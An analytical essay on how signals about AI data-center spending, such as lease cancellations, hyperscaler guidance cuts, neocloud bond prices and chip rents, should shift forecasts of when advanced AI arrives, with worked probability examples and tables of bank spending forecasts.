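Lease reports would accompany more pullbacks than guidance cuts do, but they also give ten times as many false alarms.

The last column is easy to forget because newspapers don't report an absence of lease cancellations. If a report of cancellations makes a pullback more likely, a year without one must make it less likely, and here the year without one should move the forecast further than a report would. A reply in the forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* applies the same rule to markets, arguing that anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a collapse should shorten them during a boom.

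The starting probability matters as much as the news. A forecaster who began at 30% would move to 44% after the lease report and 84% after the guidance cuts.

### From a pullback to a delay

The second step multiplies the change in probability by the length of the delay:

extra expected delay = (new probability − old probability) × delay if a pullback happens

If a pullback would delay advanced AI by three years, the lease report adds about two and a half months to the forecast and the guidance cuts add about seventeen. These figures count only the increase in the probability of a pullback, because the forecast already included 3.6 months for the original 10% probability.

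These figures average two very different futures. After the guidance cuts, someone who expects advanced AI in 2031 if spending holds up should put 43% on 2031 and 57% on 2034, with little chance of a date in between.

Three years is also a long delay. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute would have to grow at half its usual rate for six years to cause it. If spending on chips halved, as telecom investment did after 2000, total compute would still grow at about 40% of its usual rate in the first year. If growth stayed at that rate for three years, advanced AI would be delayed by about 1.8 years. With that shorter delay, the lease report would add a month and a half to the forecast, and the guidance cuts would add ten months.

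A fall in investment would also take time to slow AI. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in *AI stocks could crash* that a crash could cause a "modest lengthening of AI timelines" by leaving less money to invest. A reader later suggested that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI depends on investment that keeps multiplying. Todd agreed that a lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but said that new advances might attract investors back before a cut had much effect. The reader then thought it less likely that lower investment and weaker AI would keep reinforcing each other.

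A spending cut that takes two years to affect AI models can't delay AI that arrives within a year, so people with the shortest timelines have the least reason to follow data-center leases. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. At 50%, the expected effect of a cut that affected models only from 2028 would fall by half, from the seventeen months to about eight and a half.

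Governments might shorten the delay further. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that the United States and China would probably use state money to keep building if private companies no longer could, because neither would want to lose the race. That is possible, but replacing even half of the four hyperscalers' spending would cost more than $350 billion a year.

### Counting the same news twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signals is correct only if the signals are independent of each other both when a pullback is coming and when it isn't. Financial signals rarely are. In October 2026, AI shares fell around the world, CoreWeave's bonds dropped, Oracle's debt became more expensive to insure and Elice's shares sank on their first day of trading. Suppose each event alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the four are treated as independent, their combined ratio is 16, which raises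 a 10% chance of a pullback to 64%. But if the same investor nervousness caused all four, their combined ratio is little more than 2, which raises the chance to about 18%.

The same problem affects lease reports. A second analyst who calls the same brokers will probably hear the same story. If that analyst confirms the first report 95% of the time in pullback years and 90% of the time in other years, the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 and raises the forecaster's probability of a pullback from 16.7% to 17.4%.

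Even guidance cuts can share a harmless cause, such as a fall in memory prices. If that possibility raised the chance of two cuts in an ordinary year from 5% to 20%, the ratio would fall from 12 to 3, and the cuts would raise the forecaster's probability to 25% instead of 57%.

### Early signals and clear signals

The earliest signals are mostly the hardest to interpret. This table ranks them by how much weight they deserve in a timeline forecast.

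| Signal | How early | How clear | Easiest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lower guidance at several hyperscalers | Late, with quarterly results | Clear, especially if it covers the next year too | Taking an accounting change, late delivery or cheaper parts for a cut |
| 2. Lenders refuse neocloud loans backed by strong customers | Months before the chips would have arrived | Fairly clear for neoclouds | Assuming hyperscalers can't borrow either |
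| 3. Dropped leases | Often years before the building would open | Unclear alone | Overlooking the next tenant |
| 4. Projects stopped by opposition or lack of power | Often years before opening | Clear about the site, unclear about the total | Counting every announcement as lost compute |
| 5. Falling prices of a neocloud's unsecured bonds | Daily | Unclear | Taking one company's debts for weak demand |
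| 6. Falling AI share prices | Immediate | Least clear | Taking lower profits for less computing |

Share prices come last because they can move a long way while spending plans don't. China's STAR 50 index of technology companies fell about 40% from its midyear peak by late October 2026, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026). In the same weeks, the four American hyperscalers confirmed plans to spend at least $720 billion. Chinese investors may still have been right about their own market. Alibaba has since indicated that it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

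An early signal is most useful as a reason to look for a clearer one. Bond sales may help forecast 2028 spending. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and much of that money is for projects in 2028. If sales fell well short, forecasters would see the shortfall before the companies gave their 2028 guidance.

### Checks on chips and customers

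Four other measures help show whether a worrying signal reflects a wider fall in demand.

Chip makers' orders cover all buyers, so they don't fall when work moves from one cloud company to another. But orders can stay high after construction stalls. Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses because there was no electricity to run it.

The rental price of chips comes closer to measuring current demand than lease cancellations or spending guidance do. Forecasters do best to follow a single chip model and to give less weight to a fall in the rental price of old chips just after a new generation arrives. A fall in rents for the newest chips would be a stronger sign of a slowdown.

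The share of installed capacity in use shows whether companies have customers for what they already own. Chips idle for lack of power indicate a supply constraint, while chips that have power but no work suggest overbuilding. Companies seldom publish this figure, so outsiders rely on vacancy rates and what executives tell investors.

AI revenue shows what customers will pay, but because prices keep changing, a forecaster should compare it with the amount of work customers run.

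A cross-check can reverse a large update. For example, the forecaster who put the probability of a pullback at 57% after two guidance cuts could check whether chip rents are still rising. If rents rise after such cuts in 10% of pullback years and 60% of other years, rising rents have a likelihood ratio of one sixth, and the probability falls back to 18%. If rents don't rise, the ratio is 2.25 and the probability reaches 75%. The 10% and 60% must describe years in which the cuts have already happened, or the forecaster would again count one cause twice. Rising rents are also consistent with a long supply constraint, which needs a separate estimate.

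### What forecasters expect spending to do

In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 13% chance of a significant pullback in AI capital spending by the end of 2026. Several kinds of evidence could count towards a pullback, including two consecutive quarterly falls in total spending, guidance cuts of 15% or more at two companies, and the cancellation of several very large projects.

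Most of these were already nearly impossible. The fourth-quarter results would come too late, and spending by the largest companies had just risen from $131.6 billion to $171.2 billion in one quarter. Part of the 13% came from the risk that someone would read the rules literally and count cancelled projects as a pullback while total spending rose, so the chance of a real pullback was lower than 13%. In October, Microsoft lowered its guidance by about 3%, and the other three hyperscalers did not lower theirs.

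Questions about a dollar total are easier to settle. One example, on Mantic, is whether the combined capital spending of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will pass certain thresholds. But a higher total could reflect either more chips or more expensive ones.

Banks and research firms mostly expect spending growth to continue in 2027 and slow sharply in 2028. The UBS figures below come from Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, and the others come from 央广网. The figures cover different groups of companies.

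| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly spending nearly flat by early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| UBS | +25% | +6% |
| Entext | About +25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics | – | About −10% |

If spending grew by 6% and chips became 49% more cost-effective, the compute that companies buy would grow 1.6-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold now. That is half the current growth on a logarithmic scale. By this definition, a slowdown in 2028 is close to the standard forecast. If a timeline already includes that slowdown, it shouldn't get longer again when a company announces modest growth for 2028. But a timeline that extends the recent trend is probably too short even without bad news, unless it also includes AI speeding up its own development.

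Such forecasts have been much too low before. Mantic's page cites an RBC Wealth Management projection of $637 billion for 2027. By October, the four companies expected their 2026 spending to exceed that figure by about $90 billion.

*An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the present constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". If that is right, a small spending cut in 2027 could reduce the chance of a large one later.

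### How AI forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

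| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
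| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued.

Those 18 months also included the later reports about Microsoft's leases, Amazon's leasing pause and the first scare over CoreWeave's debt. Anyone who lengthened their timeline after each of these and never reversed the change made an existing error worse. But compute grew quickly throughout the period, so the results can't show how forecasters would do in a real pullback. Forecasts over shorter periods were also better than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking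 skills, was 20 points too low.

People who publish AI timelines mostly account for spending by building a gradual slowdown into their forecasts in advance. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that compute growth would begin slowing in about four years. The same post roughly halved the chance of fully automated AI research within three years because of the progress its author had seen that year.

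The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as training compute grew more slowly, leaving aside any speedup from AI helping to develop AI. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that this slowdown spreads the later part of its forecast over more years. A spending cut would do the same, with little effect on the chance of advanced AI in the next year or two.

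The group made its largest recent revision in response to new estimates of AI progress. METR, the research organization that measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They made this revision while CoreWeave's bonds were falling towards their low. That was reasonable, because direct measurements of AI progress should usually outweigh indirect evidence from a company's lenders.

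### Spending in a bubble

Skeptics object that high spending is weak evidence of progress, because investors can fund a technology for years before they find out that it is unprofitable. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm calls the data-center boom a bubble that will be expensive when it pops. The post that opened the forum discussion about a popped bubble gave three reasons to expect one: each tenfold increase in compute was bringing less practical benefit, these increases were getting harder to pay for, and developers were running out of training data.

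The first of these claims has held up poorly, since FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the year after the author made it in October 2025. The second has held up better, because the hyperscalers' free cash flow is shrinking.

A fall in capital spending can be much stronger evidence about AI progress than a rise. Suppose spending keeps rising next year in 95% of cases where progress continues, and in 80% of cases where it stalls, because companies have signed contracts and investors are slow to notice the stall. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally likely should raise their estimate of continued progress only from 50% to 54% if spending rises. If spending falls, they should lower it from 50% to 20%, because a fall happens in only 5% of cases where progress continues but in 20% of cases where it stalls.

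A fall in spending would be weaker evidence of an AI slowdown if its cause were plainly financial. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) separates whether AI works from whether today's investments will pay off. It predicts that the data centers will outlast many of the companies that paid for them, as railways did. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly explains that AI could transform the economy and still earn its developers too little to justify what they spent. Until the money runs out, it buys chips that researchers can use to make progress, whether or not the investors get their money back.

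It is very hard to tell when the money will run out. *"How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?"* (Ma, 2026) quotes someone who couldn't say whether the breaking point had come or was still a quarter or half a percentage point away. After many false warnings, people tend to ignore the next one. They would do better to lower its likelihood ratio, so that a different kind of warning could still change their minds.

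### Slowing AI on purpose

Governments or AI companies could also decide to slow AI down. This needs a separate estimate, because it would be hard to predict from most spending signals. An agreement to limit the training of new models could delay advanced AI while existing customers kept data centers busy. A limit on chip purchases would cut every hyperscaler's guidance at once, and mistaking that for weak demand would lead to the wrong conclusion about the technology. Spending might also stay low for as long as the limit lasted, however much revenue grew.

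Published timelines often leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues' prediction for 2027 also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", although they urge companies to pause or slow down and want an international agreement to follow.

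A reader who wants to know when advanced AI will actually arrive has to add the missing part:

chance of AI by 2030 = (chance of no slowdown × chance of AI without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of AI despite it)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by a given date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the probability of a slowdown is 20%, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by that date is 52%.

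The slower course of the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* is not evidence that the group has lengthened its timelines. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was a way to present policy recommendations.

Delays from a deliberate slowdown and a spending pullback can overlap, so the total can be less than their sum. If a treaty stopped the training of larger models for two years and spending slumped in the same two years, the labs would lose little extra time during the pause, because they couldn't have used the missing chips for that training anyway. The shortage would start to matter when the pause ended. A moratorium on data centers, by contrast, delays AI only by reducing compute, so it belongs in the two-step calculation with other supply constraints.
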